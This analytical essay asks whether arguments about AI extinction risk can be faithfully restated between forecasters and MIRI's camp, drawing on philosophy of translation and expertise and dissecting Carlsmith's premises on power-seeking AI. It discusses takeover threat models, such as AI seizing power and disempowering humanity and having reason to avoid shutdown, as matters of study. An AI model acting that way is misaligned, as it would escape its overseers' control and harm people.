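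The study involved only 22 people, and the researchers chose them partly because they seemed collaborative, so they probably understood each other better than typical members of the two camps would. The sceptics represent the forecasting camp fairly well, but the concerned group is a poor match for the doom camp. Its estimates began between 4% and 65%, well below MIRI's, and several of its members had good forecasting records. The study therefore shows how superforecasters disagree with worried researchers who are already comfortable with probabilities. Misunderstanding could play a larger part in the superforecasters' disagreement with Yudkowsky.

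### How the short-term forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the 2022 tournament's questions had answers, and superforecasters and domain experts had done about equally well overall. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the experts had given probabilities of 21.4%, 25% and 43.5% to the results that language models achieved on three standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The superforecasters had given 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had considered 2.3% likely. The superforecasters had expected it in 2035, and the experts in 2030.

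This is some evidence against the sceptics' assumption of slow change, at least for AI's abilities. It is weak evidence about whether AI systems will develop dangerous goals, or whether people could stop them. In the 2023 collaboration, the sceptics gave a 20% chance that AI would solve novel mathematical problems by 2030, and the concerned group gave only 10%. Both figures now look far too low, given the mathematical results that Christiano cited in November 2026. But neither group had expected such a success to change its estimate of the risk much, and the median concerned participant would have become slightly less worried.

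Christiano and Yudkowsky had also made a bet about the Olympiad. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Yudkowsky's forecast was 16%, and Christiano gave 4% to a version about the contest's hardest problem. After news of the gold-medal result, a commenter thought Yudkowsky had more or less won, but admitted losing track of the models behind the disagreement. A bet can show who forecast better, but people also need to remember which part of each argument it was meant to test.

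### Talking past each other in 2021

The Forecasting Research Institute studied groups, but a series of conversations from 2021 shows misunderstandings as they happened. The AI researcher Richard Ngo debated AI risk with Yudkowsky on the chat service Discord, with Soares moderating. Others, including Christiano, joined later, and MIRI published the transcripts almost unedited. Ngo took the risk seriously but was much less sure than Yudkowsky that catastrophe was coming.

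On 14 September, Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed about how much a surprising development in AI should weaken Yudkowsky's argument. Yudkowsky replied that he already allowed for such developments, because he had said that people should prepare for a "miracle". Ngo had not read this as practical advice, because he took a miracle to be an event of negligible probability. Yudkowsky pointed out that such events are not much use in plans. When asked for a number, he would say only that the chance of being saved by a miracle was below 10%. They cleared up the misunderstanding in a few minutes, and Ngo then said he was "significantly less confident about how much we actually disagree".

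Soon afterwards they discussed someone who turns down money out of a sense of honour. Yudkowsky said that honour might be something "you can see as helping to navigate a path through time to a destination". Ngo objected that people often don't see their moral instincts this way. About ten minutes later he realised that he had taken "you" to mean the person with the sense of honour, when Yudkowsky had meant an observer, and concluded that they had been "talking past each other". A model that restated each message in plainer words might have caught both mistakes.

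The next dispute, which lasted much longer, was about expected utility, the theory that agents choose by weighing how much they want each outcome against how likely it is. Yudkowsky relies on it to predict how a powerful AI would behave. Ngo asked what successful advance predictions the theory had made. He said people easily overestimate how well an elegant theory fits facts they already know, and that advance predictions are almost the only reliable protection against this. Yudkowsky answered that the theory makes obvious predictions, for example that people want some things more than others and look for ways around rules that stop them making money. He added that there are only two major examples of general optimisation to learn from, natural selection and humans, so people have to reason from what they have already seen.

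After about 45 minutes, Soares suggested that Yudkowsky and Ngo each paraphrase the other's position to the other's satisfaction. Yudkowsky said he would have more trouble than usual, because he found "epistemic helplessness" painful to type. Ngo had already denied recommending helplessness. They moved on without trying the exercise. Soares suspected that they disagreed about which conclusions one may draw from which observations, which is close to the difference Rosenberg and colleagues found between their two groups.

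Part of this dispute was a misunderstanding too. In a later exchange that Shah and Yudkowsky reproduced, Ngo, who did not have Yudkowsky's abstraction in his head, explained that he wanted advance predictions because he could not tell whether it was a precise concept or only an evocative metaphor. A good paraphrase in September might have made this clear sooner. But Ngo would still have wanted evidence that the concept was sound, and Yudkowsky would still have thought Ngo was asking for the wrong kind.

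Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, then summarised the debate for a newsletter and sent a draft to both men. Yudkowsky objected to the words "main argument", because he had tailored his answers to Ngo's questions. Shah had written that catastrophe would follow unless people found a way to constrain the goals of an AI's plans. Yudkowsky replied that this was "not my ontology" and that Shah's wording ruled out other possible solutions. He preferred to say that people should expect catastrophe by default. Ngo objected to "narrow AI", because he was also talking about quite general systems that were not powerful enough to destroy the world.

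Shah knew the subject well and had been careful, but his draft still contained errors that both men thought worth correcting. His summary would probably have passed the test in the 2023 collaboration, which compared broad themes. People who understand each other's main points may therefore often misunderstand the details. It is less clear how much this matters, since Shah could accept these corrections and still be more optimistic than Yudkowsky, for reasons he gave in the same draft.

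### Reasoning extracted from a podcast

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used language models to look for the sources of disagreement in a much larger body of material, 491 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, which is known for long interviews with AI researchers and executives. The models summarised what each guest said about AI's risks and effects, then broke each guest's argument into a conclusion and its premises, including any that the guest seemed to assume without stating. Two models did each task separately, and a third compared their outputs with the source and determined the final version.

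The models sorted the premises into five types: factual (what is or was the case), forecast (what will be), causal (what leads to what), evaluative (what is good or bad) and definitional (what something counts as). To find disagreements about existential risk, the models compared every optimistic argument with every pessimistic one, leaving out pairs from the same speaker. The conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of the 9,182 pairs. For the contradictory pairs, the models identified the incompatible claims and determined which would remain if the others were resolved. Koçak and colleagues call these the root disagreements.

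On average, 40.1% of the root disagreements in a pair were causal, 25.7% were about forecasts, 19.0% were about facts and 11.1% were about values. That leaves about 4% for definitions, the type Koçak and colleagues think translation can resolve. Their comparison of Yann LeCun, an optimist, with Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, is typical. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about two questions that defining terms would not settle: whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether good AI systems could make a disaster recoverable.

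Koçak and colleagues' result fits the 2023 collaboration, where forecasts and beliefs about how the world works also mattered more than values. But most of these guests never spoke to each other, so the study cannot show whether they would have understood each other, and its 4% figure does not measure misunderstanding. The study may also miss cases like the "miracle" exchange, because if the model treats a word as meaning the same thing for both speakers, it will record a disagreement about facts or forecasts. In the other 18% of pairs, the optimist's and pessimist's conclusions were compatible, so some apparent opponents may not be opponents.

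Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments. They found nothing invented and had reservations about only four. This is good evidence that the models can extract premises, but the reviewers did not check the harder task of sorting thousands of disagreements by their causes.

The study also suggests where misunderstandings might start. Across all AI topics, the arguments for 76% of the conclusions depended on at least one unstated premise. Speakers left out about a third of their causal premises and about 40% of their definitions. A listener from another camp has to fill these gaps and may fill them wrongly. A restatement could include the missing premises if the speaker confirmed them.

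### How much could better restatement remove?

For people like those in the 2023 collaboration, restating each side's arguments better would probably close only a small part of the gap. The gap shrank by a fifth over eight weeks of reading, forum debate and paired calls, and half of those in the concerned group who lowered their estimates did so because of political news. A language model might explain each side better than the participants did, but it would have to do so far better to close a gap between 0.12% and 20%.

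Translation could help more among ordinary members of the camps, who have not spent weeks on the other side's arguments. It might also help more between superforecasters and MIRI, because the collaboration hardly represented MIRI's strongest views. There is no good estimate of the gain in either case. Even there, the 2021 conversations suggest that restating arguments would clear up confusion about words more easily than disagreement about what counts as evidence.

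This evidence better supports the more modest argument for translation, that it could help the camps find their cruxes. Sceptics and concerned participants agreed on more than one would expect from their headline numbers, and much of their remaining disagreement was about timing, the goals AI systems will have, and how well society will respond. A forecaster who read an accurate restatement of MIRI's case might keep the same P(doom) but would know more exactly which step to reject.

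## Whether an argument can be carried from one frame to another

Translation between camps can work only if the receiving camp's frame can express what the source camp thinks. Kindi (2019) writes in *A Reconsideration of the Relation Between Kuhnian Incommensurability and Translation* that people used to assume scientific texts, unlike literary ones, posed no problem for translators. That changed in the early 1960s, when Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend argued that rival scientific theories can be incommensurable, meaning that they share no measure by which to compare them.

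### Kuhn on translating a theory and learning its language

Kuhn began with passages in old scientific texts that seemed to be nonsense. He came to think that modern readers were giving some words their later meanings, and that the passages made sense once readers recovered the earlier ones. Historians usually attributed such passages to the author's confusion. Kuhn first applied the word "incommensurable" to differences of method, observation and concept. *Kuhn's Changing Concept of Incommensurability* traces how he narrowed it to language and finally to local failures of translation between small sets of terms.

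Kuhn (1990), in *The Road Since Structure*, gave the late version of the argument. It concerns kind terms, such as "dog", "gold" and "planet":

1. In any community's classification, two kinds share members only if one kind includes the other. No dog is also a cat.
2. Two communities can have classifications that cut across each other in some area.
3. To translate a statement about that area, one community would have to add a kind that partly overlaps one it already has, which the first premise forbids.

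Some statements that make sense in one community cannot be made in the other's terms. Ptolemy's followers counted the sun and moon as planets but not the Earth, and Copernicus's followers did the reverse. Kuhn concludes that the Copernican statement "planets travel around the sun" has no equivalent in the Ptolemaic classification. He also cites an everyday example from a semantics textbook. French has several words for floor coverings, including *tapis*, *paillasson* and *carpette*, so no single French sentence is true in exactly the situations where "the cat sat on the mat" is true.

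People can still understand each other, because anyone can learn the other classification, as historians do. But Kuhn says that this process "produces bilinguals, not translators". This was a change from 1970, when he advised scientists whose communication had broken down to become translators. Bilinguals have to remember which community they are talking to, because a statement made in one classification can mislead people who use the other.

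The AI risk dispute may contain a few terms of this kind. Suppose one camp calls an AI "aligned" if it does what people ask in tests, and the other only if its goals would stay harmless however powerful it became. An obedient chatbot might be aligned only in the first sense, and a benevolent but disobedient superintelligence only in the second. A restatement that kept the word "aligned" would be wrong, even though it read smoothly. The writer could fix this by explaining the second sense in a sentence or two, but Kuhn would count that as teaching language rather than translating. His first premise also looks too strict for everyday use, since people can handle many overlapping categories once someone has pointed out the overlap.

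The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories* distinguishes failures of translation from methodological incommensurability, in which comparing two theories means weighing values that themselves change over time. The methodological kind matters more here, and Ngo and Yudkowsky's disagreement over Ngo's demand for advance predictions was an example of it. Translation doesn't resolve such disagreements. Yudkowsky could have stated Ngo's standard accurately and still thought it the wrong one to apply.

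Kuhn also gives a reason to limit translation. He came to think that powerful intellectual tools require specialised vocabularies, and that the barriers between fields might be necessary for knowledge to grow. If he was right, a camp that always wrote in terms its critics liked might never develop its own ideas very far.

### Quine's rabbit

Kuhn's bilingual can find no adequate translation. In *Word and Object* (1960), the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine raised nearly the opposite problem, that a translator may find too many. He imagined a linguist studying a language that no outsider knows. A rabbit runs past, a local says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". But wherever there is a rabbit there are also attached rabbit parts and brief stages of a rabbit's life, so the word could mean either of those. Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points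 at its parts. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but would first have to translate "same", and could translate it as "part of the same animal as" and still take "gavagai" to mean rabbit parts.

Quine argued that translation is indeterminate, meaning that there may be several equally good translations that disagree, and no answer to which is right. His first premise is that the only evidence for a translation is what people say, and what they will agree to, in observable circumstances. His second is that conflicting translations can fit all this evidence if the linguist adjusts the rest of the dictionary to suit. His third is that meaning involves no further fact that could make one of these translations correct. Kuhn thought Quine had misdescribed the linguist, who was learning a language and need not translate it at all.

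The third premise is the most controversial, but the first two are enough to cast doubt on a restatement that readers accept. MIRI writes that a capable AI would have goals. One restatement might say that the AI contains a description of an outcome and compares its plans with it. Another might say only that the AI tends to bring about the same outcome in many different circumstances. MIRI's researchers could accept either, and both are plausible accounts of a chess program. But the restatements differ on what someone would find inside the system, and so on whether an inspection that found no stored goal should reassure anyone. Acceptance by the community that made the argument is therefore good evidence for a restatement only if someone has asked about cases where the possible readings have different implications.

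Quine thought that the problem also arises between speakers of the same language. We usually take our neighbours' words to mean what ours do, but this is itself a choice of translation. Ngo made that choice with the word "miracle" in 2021, and a few minutes of further talk showed that it was wrong.

### Davidson and the principle of charity

Donald Davidson, who had learned a great deal from Quine, thought that talk of untranslatable ways of seeing the world went too far. His paper "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme" (1974) argues roughly as follows:

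1. We have grounds for thinking that someone is speaking a language only if we can interpret much of what they say.
2. What people say depends on both what their words mean and what they believe, and an interpreter begins without knowing either.
3. The interpreter can get started only by assuming that the speaker is right about most things, by the interpreter's own standards, and working out the meanings from there.

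The third premise is the principle of charity. If the argument is sound, we could never have reason to say that a people's language was wholly untranslatable into ours. Davidson pointed out that Kuhn himself explains pre-revolutionary science in modern English. He also doubted that anyone could draw a firm line between having different concepts and having different beliefs. If a friend calls a ketch a "yawl", the friend may have misjudged where the rear mast stands or may use the word differently. When the friend has good eyesight and a clear view, the more charitable reading is that the friend uses the word differently.

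One objection to the first premise is that a language might exist even if we could never recognise it. This hardly matters for the AI risk dispute, because forecasters and MIRI share English, arithmetic and a great many beliefs about computers, companies and people. Davidson's argument therefore gives good reason to expect that most of what one camp says can be restated for the other. The argument is less of a threat to Kuhn's late position, which concerns only a few terms and accepts that people can learn them.

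However, a charitable interpreter who tries to maximise agreement may overlook a real disagreement. For example, a forecaster who reads MIRI's claim that extinction is "the default outcome" may think that no sensible person could be so sure about an unprecedented event, and conclude that MIRI means the risk is too high to ignore. Most forecasters would accept that statement, but it is a different claim from MIRI's.

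In *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* (2022), a public discussion held around March 2022 about the debates between Yudkowsky, Ngo and others, one participant wondered why Yudkowsky's opponents seemed to offer possibilities that were merely "not absurd" instead of speaking from their "mainline", a term of Yudkowsky's. Shah took a mainline to be one detailed future that a person is very confident in. This seemed to him such an obviously bad way to think about an uncertain future that he suspected he had misunderstood the term. Another participant then described a technique of imagining one concrete future, not necessarily a likely one, that fits all of one's assumptions, to check that they are consistent.

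Shah agreed that this was very useful and said that, if this was the meaning, he and others already did it. But he would not have called it a mainline prediction, and he thought it fitted the first participant's usage badly. Both of the other participants were guessing at what Yudkowsky had in mind. They had found a reading that Shah could accept and that left hardly anything to disagree about. The disagreement may really have been that small, or their charitable reading may have made it look smaller than it was.

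Davidson said that charity makes disagreement intelligible, and he did not want interpreters to remove all of it. He left room for errors that an interpreter can explain. In 1973 the philosopher Richard Grandy proposed a useful amendment, that interpreters should attribute the beliefs a person would reasonably have in the speaker's position, even if they are false. A forecaster following Grandy's rule would ask what someone who had spent twenty years on MIRI's questions, with MIRI's assumptions, would probably think. That person might well think extinction is over 90% likely.

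### Trading zones

Groups can also work together without settling what the other side means. The historian Peter Galison noticed that physicists who build instruments, run experiments and develop theories have different standards of proof and partly different vocabularies, yet cooperate all the time. In *Trading with the Enemy* (2010), Galison explains how studies of pidgins, the simplified languages that form where peoples meet, helped him understand this. He calls the places where such groups meet trading zones. Two people who swap a salt shaker for a statuette have to agree only on the exchange, though the statuette may be a religious object to one of them and an ornament to the other.

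Galison's smallest example is a disagreement between mathematicians and string theorists over a single number. Mathematicians had spent decades counting the curves of various types that one can draw on a certain surface. They had found 2,875 of the first type and 609,250 of the second, and by 1990 two Norwegians had computed a figure of 2,682,549,425 for the third. String theorists, using methods that the mathematicians found incomprehensible, got 317,206,375. The Norwegians then discovered an error in their program, and their corrected figure matched the string theorists'. The mathematicians and string theorists started trying to understand each other, and within a few years they were writing papers together and discussing how to train students in both fields.

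The AI risk camps would benefit from a number like the curve count, which had a correct answer that both sides could calculate independently, but they don't have one. Even the best question from the 2023 collaboration was expected to close only a little of the gap between the camps. P(doom) is a more familiar number for them to exchange. Yudkowsky complains that it hides different pictures of the world, but a trading zone normally works that way. People with the same P(doom) can cooperate on a safety policy that it supports, but they won't learn each other's reasons from it.

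In the 1960s James Bjorken and Sidney Drell wrote a two-volume textbook on quantum field theory that shows what can be lost when an argument is rewritten for another community. The first volume, for a wider audience that included experimentalists, turned Feynman diagrams, a method for calculating how particles interact, into what they called "a bag of tricks". Readers learned to draw the diagrams, apply the rules and work out the answer. The second volume, for theorists, supplied the proofs and explored where the method failed. Galison calls the first style "out-talk". It left out the exceptions, the mathematical difficulties and the reasons why the rules work, though it was not easy, and some of its calculations were more elaborate than the proofs.

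A restatement of MIRI's argument in the style of Bjorken and Drell's first volume might list which abilities forecasters should watch for and how much each should raise their estimate. Forecasters could use these rules straight away, but they could not tell from them when the rules would stop applying. This matters because MIRI thinks the most important change comes when AI systems grow much more capable than the ones we can test. Bjorken and Drell suggested that their diagrams might outlive the theory behind them, and a popular restatement could similarly displace MIRI's original argument.

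Trade can also change the partners. During the Second World War the physicist Julian Schwinger worked with radio engineers on radar and learned to ignore any detail of a device that did not affect the relation between its input and output. He later used the same approach in fundamental physics, so the engineers' way of calculating entered the theory even though they had much less prestige than the theorists. Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, is more sceptical about joint languages and has said that he never met a scientific pidgin in his own fieldwork. He thinks it is easier for one member of a group to learn the other group's language and act as an ambassador.

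### Interactional expertise

Collins became something like such an ambassador himself. From the mid-1990s he spent so much time with gravitational wave physicists that he began arguing with them about technical matters, although he could not do their work. In *Expertise Revisited I*, Collins and Evans (2015) call this ability interactional expertise, which is fluency in the language of a practice. A person can acquire it without taking part in the practice. They contrast it with contributory expertise, the ability to do the work. A sports coach who never played the sport has interactional but not contributory expertise. Collins later passed as a gravitational wave physicist in a question-and-answer test.

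Collins and Evans conjecture that, in principle, no test that uses language alone could distinguish a person with full interactional expertise from a practitioner, though they admit that this may be wrong. They also think that such fluency is parasitic, because it would decay or become distorted without regular contact with people who do the work.

An argument from 2000 shows how demanding the standard is. Barry Barish directed LIGO, a project to detect gravitational waves with instruments four kilometres long. Collins argued to him that work on a 40-metre prototype had not taught the team enough about noise in the full-size instruments. Barish replied that the prototype was already quiet enough, and that making the instrument a hundred times longer would provide the remaining sensitivity. In a commentary on the transcript, Collins stops here and challenges the reader to work out what Collins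 said next. He asked whether the prototype used "power recycling", which the full-size instrument would need to have enough light. It did not, so the larger instrument might have sources of noise that nobody had seen. Barish accepted this but regarded such noise as a tedious engineering problem, not a fundamental one.

Collins concludes from this that a clear account of a science makes readers feel they understand it, even though most of them would still not have known what to say to Barish. The lesson applies to every restatement, so a forecaster who has read an excellent version of MIRI's argument may be in the same position. One could test this by raising a new objection and seeing whether the forecaster can predict MIRI's answer.

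### Could a language model have it?

Language models seem like obvious candidates for interactional expertise, since they learn from language and do not take part in the practices it describes. Collins used to say that computers could not have it because they could not be socialised into a community. In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* (2024), he accepts that language models come much closer to human socialisation than earlier AI did. But he still sees a crucial difference, because a child or a new scientist learns from a small group of people who can be trusted to describe the world consistently, while a model is "born into a body of text" in which every opinion appears. He thinks this makes models brilliant at writing fluent prose and translating between natural languages, but unreliable on substance.

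*Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) develops the point with an earlier study, in which Collins sent gravitational wave physicists a professional-looking paper by a physics professor that attacked the standard design of their detectors. The physicists recognised it as fringe work and decided not to pursue it. Some had never heard of the author or the journal, and others noticed something about the style. Collins and Thorne argue that scientists learn this kind of judgement mostly through conversation in small groups, which models cannot join. A model trained only on a field's publications would have "primary source knowledge" in Evans and Collins's classification, as summarised by a reader in *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises* (2009). This ranks below interactional expertise because people who know only the literature may not know which parts of it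 matter to the field.

Later work by Collins makes similar complaints. For *Large language models eroding science understanding* (2026), Collins, Grote and colleagues set up models to prioritise selected fringe papers, compared their answers with those of experts, and concluded that such material can easily influence a model. This shows that models are pliable, though telling them to favour particular papers is a severe test of their judgement. Cardiff Met's *New research identifies fundamental weaknesses in AI language models* (2026) describes another paper, which argues that models have a "response imperative", a tendency to answer whether or not they have a reliable basis. A model with this tendency would attribute a view to MIRI on a question MIRI had never considered, and a reader might not be able to tell.

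Collins and Thorne's general view of the technology has held up less well. Writing largely in 2025, they held that models improve mainly because people write more for them to learn from, and that models could search the literature like a doctoral student but not supply the original thought. The mathematical results that Christiano cited in November 2026 are strong evidence against this, because nobody had written those proofs down for a model to learn from. The results do less damage to Collins and Thorne's point about judgement, because they had always allowed that machines might contribute to fields whose procedures everyone agrees on. Mathematics is such a field, since mathematicians agree on what a proof is, but the AI risk camps disagree about what counts as a good argument. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace the wider dispute over whether models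 have human-like linguistic abilities to deep philosophical disagreements about language and cognition, so better performance may not end it.

The doom camp also differs from gravitational wave physics in that much of its informal conversation takes place in writing, on public forums and in chats like those of 2021. Collins and Thorne count emails and text messages as a continuation of speech between people who already know each other. A model trained on this material has read a good deal of what people in another field would say over coffee. It might come closer to fluency in MIRI's language than Collins's argument suggests, though it would still miss private conversations and anything the camp has worked out since the model's training ended. Collins and Thorne think a model placed inside an expert community could learn from its talk much as Collins did, but would lack the general apprenticeship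 in physics that the physicists had before they specialised.

### Inhabiting Yudkowsky's worldview

Ngo reached a conclusion close to Kuhn's after debating Yudkowsky. He found Yudkowsky's central intuitions about intelligence fairly plausible but thought Yudkowsky relied on them too heavily. He suspected that further debate would run into the same difference in their attitudes to abstract theories. He therefore suggested that people stop debating Yudkowsky's worldview for a while and try "to inhabit it deeply enough to rederive his conclusions". They might then find new explanations of those conclusions, which could lead to clearer cruxes.

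This is language learning, and only the last step resembles translation. A person who can rederive a conclusion knows how the argument continues when someone objects, as Collins did with Barish, while someone who has only read a restatement usually does not. But a person who works hard to see the world as Yudkowsky does may forget the reasons for doubting him. Kuhn's advice that bilinguals remember which language they are speaking is a sensible precaution.

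*A case for AI alignment being difficult* comes close to carrying out Ngo's suggestion. Its writer sets out a model of the problem learned mainly from Yudkowsky, and less from Christiano, "explained in my own terms". The writer expects to do well in an ideological Turing test on the difficulty of alignment, which would mean stating Yudkowsky's view so that people who hold it could not tell the statement from one of their own. In the essay, though, the writer deliberately looks for a position that they find possible and that is close enough to Yudkowsky's for the two to "talk in the same language". Many restatements do the same without saying so. The essay may be more useful for finding a crux, but a reader who wanted to know what Yudkowsky thinks would need the Turing test version.

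### Which parts of an argument should survive?

Some parts of an argument can move between frames without losing what matters, but for other parts this is doubtful. Claims about events that anyone can check should carry over best, since Quine's linguist and Galison's traders can both rely on them. Single steps of reasoning should usually carry over too. For example, a forecaster can follow the inference from having a goal to having a reason to avoid shutdown, because both camps reason in much the same way about chess programs and people.

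Central concepts such as "goal" and "aligned" are harder to translate. A restatement has to explain them with examples of where the source camp would and would not apply them, so a faithful version may be longer than the original. A short version in familiar words probably replaces the concept with one readers already have.

The weight that a camp gives to an argument will often be lost entirely in translation. A restatement can include MIRI's confidence of more than 90% and the reasons for it, but a forecaster who distrusts long theoretical arguments will still discount the conclusion. Adding statistics might persuade the forecaster, but MIRI's confidence never rested on them. In the other direction, Yudkowsky could check Freitas-Groff's arithmetic in seconds and would still deny that AGI belongs on the list of inventions.

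A fixed text is least able to convey how the source camp would answer an objection that nobody has raised yet. A language model has an advantage here because the reader can put the objection to it. Whether its answer is one MIRI would give depends on how well the model has learned MIRI's way of thinking, and only people who already understand that way of thinking can judge.

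## What a faithful restatement has to keep

The fidelity of a restatement depends on how well it keeps six parts of the original argument:

1. The claim and its scope. MIRI expects extinction if developers build superhuman AI with present methods and governments do not intervene. A version without those conditions makes a different prediction.
2. The premises, including any that the source camp takes for granted.
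3. The way the premises combine. Some arguments collapse if one premise is false, while others offer several separate reasons and can afford to lose one.
4. The stated confidence. "Probably" is weaker than "upward of 90%".
5. The kind of evidence. Freitas-Groff relies on a historical record, and MIRI on an account of how goal-directed systems behave.
6. What would count against the argument.

A restatement can keep some of these parts and lose others, so a single fidelity score would not show which ones it kept. It can also add support, which readers in the receiving camp often need, but it should mark these additions as not coming from the source camp. The sixth part is a useful check on the rest. If a finding would badly damage the restatement but leave the original unaffected, the two are different arguments. Passing this check does not show that they are the same, because two arguments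 can share a weak point and have little else in common.

### Summaries, steelmen and reframings

A summary shortens an argument, often for readers who already share its assumptions. It can leave things out, but what remains should be right. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) estimated about a 5% chance that by 2070 AI systems with the wrong objectives would cause a catastrophe by seizing power in a way that made six specific premises true. *Power seeking AI and existential risk*, a published summary, kept the 5% but applied it to a broader claim, that advanced AI causes an existential catastrophe. That would include catastrophes in which people misuse AI, which Carlsmith had set aside.

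Someone building a steelman may drop or replace an argument's weak premises to make it stronger. Carlsmith's report is a good steelman of the doom camp's case. It avoids relying on the idea that an AI maximises a utility function, and it puts less weight on a sudden leap in ability or on one system dominating the world. Forecasters often reject those ideas, so they find the argument stronger without them. But Yudkowsky relies on expected utility. If a language model presented Carlsmith's version as Yudkowsky's argument, a forecaster who could refute Yudkowsky's central premise might never learn that his argument depends on it. Carlsmith doesn't present his version as Yudkowsky's, and he lists his departures from earlier writers.

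A persuasive reframing aims to change what readers believe or do, so it fails if nobody agrees with it. For example, someone could tell forecasters that even a 1% chance of AI killing everyone justifies strict rules. Some forecasters might then support the policy MIRI wants, but they would learn nothing about why MIRI expects extinction. A faithful restatement has to convey that reasoning, and it can succeed even if every reader rejects the argument.

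A writer who has to change an argument can show the changes. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) sets Carlsmith's premises beside its own versions in a table and warns that they are not identical. One of the review's conditions is that some AI systems know that they are AI systems and whether they are still in training. Carlsmith's version is that the systems understand what they could achieve by gaining power over people. A system might meet either condition without the other, and readers can notice this by comparing the two in the table.

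### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith also stated the case for catastrophe as a chain of conditional probabilities, which forecasters can use. Each premise gets the probability it would have if all the earlier ones were true, and multiplying these probabilities gives the chance that all six premises are true. Soares later put his own off-the-cuff numbers into the same chain in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

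| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Carlsmith's running total | Soares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. People can affordably build AI that plans, understands power and outperforms the best humans at tasks that confer it | 65% | 65% | 85% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% | 100% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% | 90% |
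| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 95% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% | 95% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 100% |

Soares's factors multiply to 69%, more than thirteen times Carlsmith's total.

Carlsmith based his 65% for the first premise mainly on his own forecast of AI progress and invited readers to substitute theirs. Progress since 2021 makes 65% look low, but raising it to 100% would lift his total only to 7.9%. He doubted the second premise a little because collections of specialised programs might do most of the useful work without planning like an agent. On the third, he expected perfect safety to be very hard, but thought training might remove enough of the tendency to seek power. On the fourth, he expected smaller accidents to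 serve as warnings. He gave the fifth a low probability because $1 trillion in damage, about the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, is far less than control of the world. He had not thought much about the sixth.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%. Raising the first two factors to 100% would bring the product only to 9.9%, so he must have become more worried about at least one of the later steps, or about catastrophes outside the chain.

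About two thirds of the gap between Carlsmith's and Soares's estimates, measured on a logarithmic scale, comes from the third and fifth premises. Soares thinks few AI systems would be able to do a trillion dollars of damage but unable to kill everyone, so he expects few large warnings. He also expects governments to waste any they get, and cites their response to the coronavirus pandemic. Carlsmith thought that if a rogue AI killed 50 million people before anyone got it under control, countries might ban the research and threaten to bomb those that continued. Splitting the argument into premises turns a general difference in pessimism into questions both men could argue about, and a restatement meant to find cruxes should do the same.

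The chain is less good at showing where its numbers come from. Carlsmith had two outside-view doubts: very specific pictures of the future usually turn out wrong, and most of the people he discussed the subject with already shared his concern. He tried to allow for both "hazily" in his numbers, so a reader cannot tell how much of any factor reflects the argument and how much the doubts. He also found that using low or high inputs could move the total between about 1% and 40%. The chain does not convey the doom camp's certainty very well either. One reader of Soares's comments thought Yudkowsky's picture of AI made sense, but admitted being unable to pass an ideological Turing test for someone more than 95% sure of it.

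### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky thinks people can make almost anything look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages. His main example, in Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination, and gave him at most a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall. By the following March Trump had passed four stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put it at 75%.

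A low estimate may have been reasonable in August. The mistake was probably in the last two factors, because anyone who had passed four stages was a stronger candidate than Silver had supposed. Forecasters find this hard to allow for in advance because they have to imagine being surprised several times and learning from each surprise. They may also include an unnecessary stage, as Silver did with a contested convention. And people tend to avoid extreme probabilities, so every extra stage lowers the total.

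An example with invented numbers shows how much correlation between stages can matter. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy, and that a catastrophe requires three things to go wrong. Each has a 90% chance of going wrong if alignment is hard and a 10% chance if it is easy. Each therefore has a 50% chance overall, and multiplying the three gives 12.5%. But the correct total is the average of 0.9³ and 0.1³, or 36.5%. After the first failure, alignment is probably hard, so the chance of the second rises to 82%, and after both, the chance of the third rises to 89%.

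Carlsmith used conditional probabilities and discussed the danger, so he avoided the simplest form of the mistake. Soares suspects that Carlsmith still set the later probabilities too low. Someone who gives every premise about 50% to look reasonably uncertain will get 12.5% with three premises and 1.6% with six. Soares notes that Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and worries that the argument's form largely determined the answer. Soares's own estimate fell as expected, from 77% with three premises to 69% with six.

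Carlsmith's estimate barely moved. His three-premise version multiplies 65%, 35% and 20% to get 4.6%. This is only weak evidence that his estimate did not depend on the number of premises, because he had deliberately tried to keep the versions consistent. He also doubted that the premises were as closely connected as Soares thought. The difficulty of alignment, for instance, seems to have little to do with how soon powerful AI arrives. The best common factor he could suggest was that Yudkowsky might be right in general.

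### One chain or many routes

Soares also objected that the form of Carlsmith's argument requires several things to go wrong for a catastrophe, but only one to go right for survival. If *n* independent events each have probability *p*, the chance that all happen is *pⁿ*, and the chance that at least one happens is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. These two probabilities can be very different for the same *n* and *p*.

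| Events, each 50% likely | Catastrophe needs all of them | Any one causes a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| 6 | 1.6% | 98.4% |

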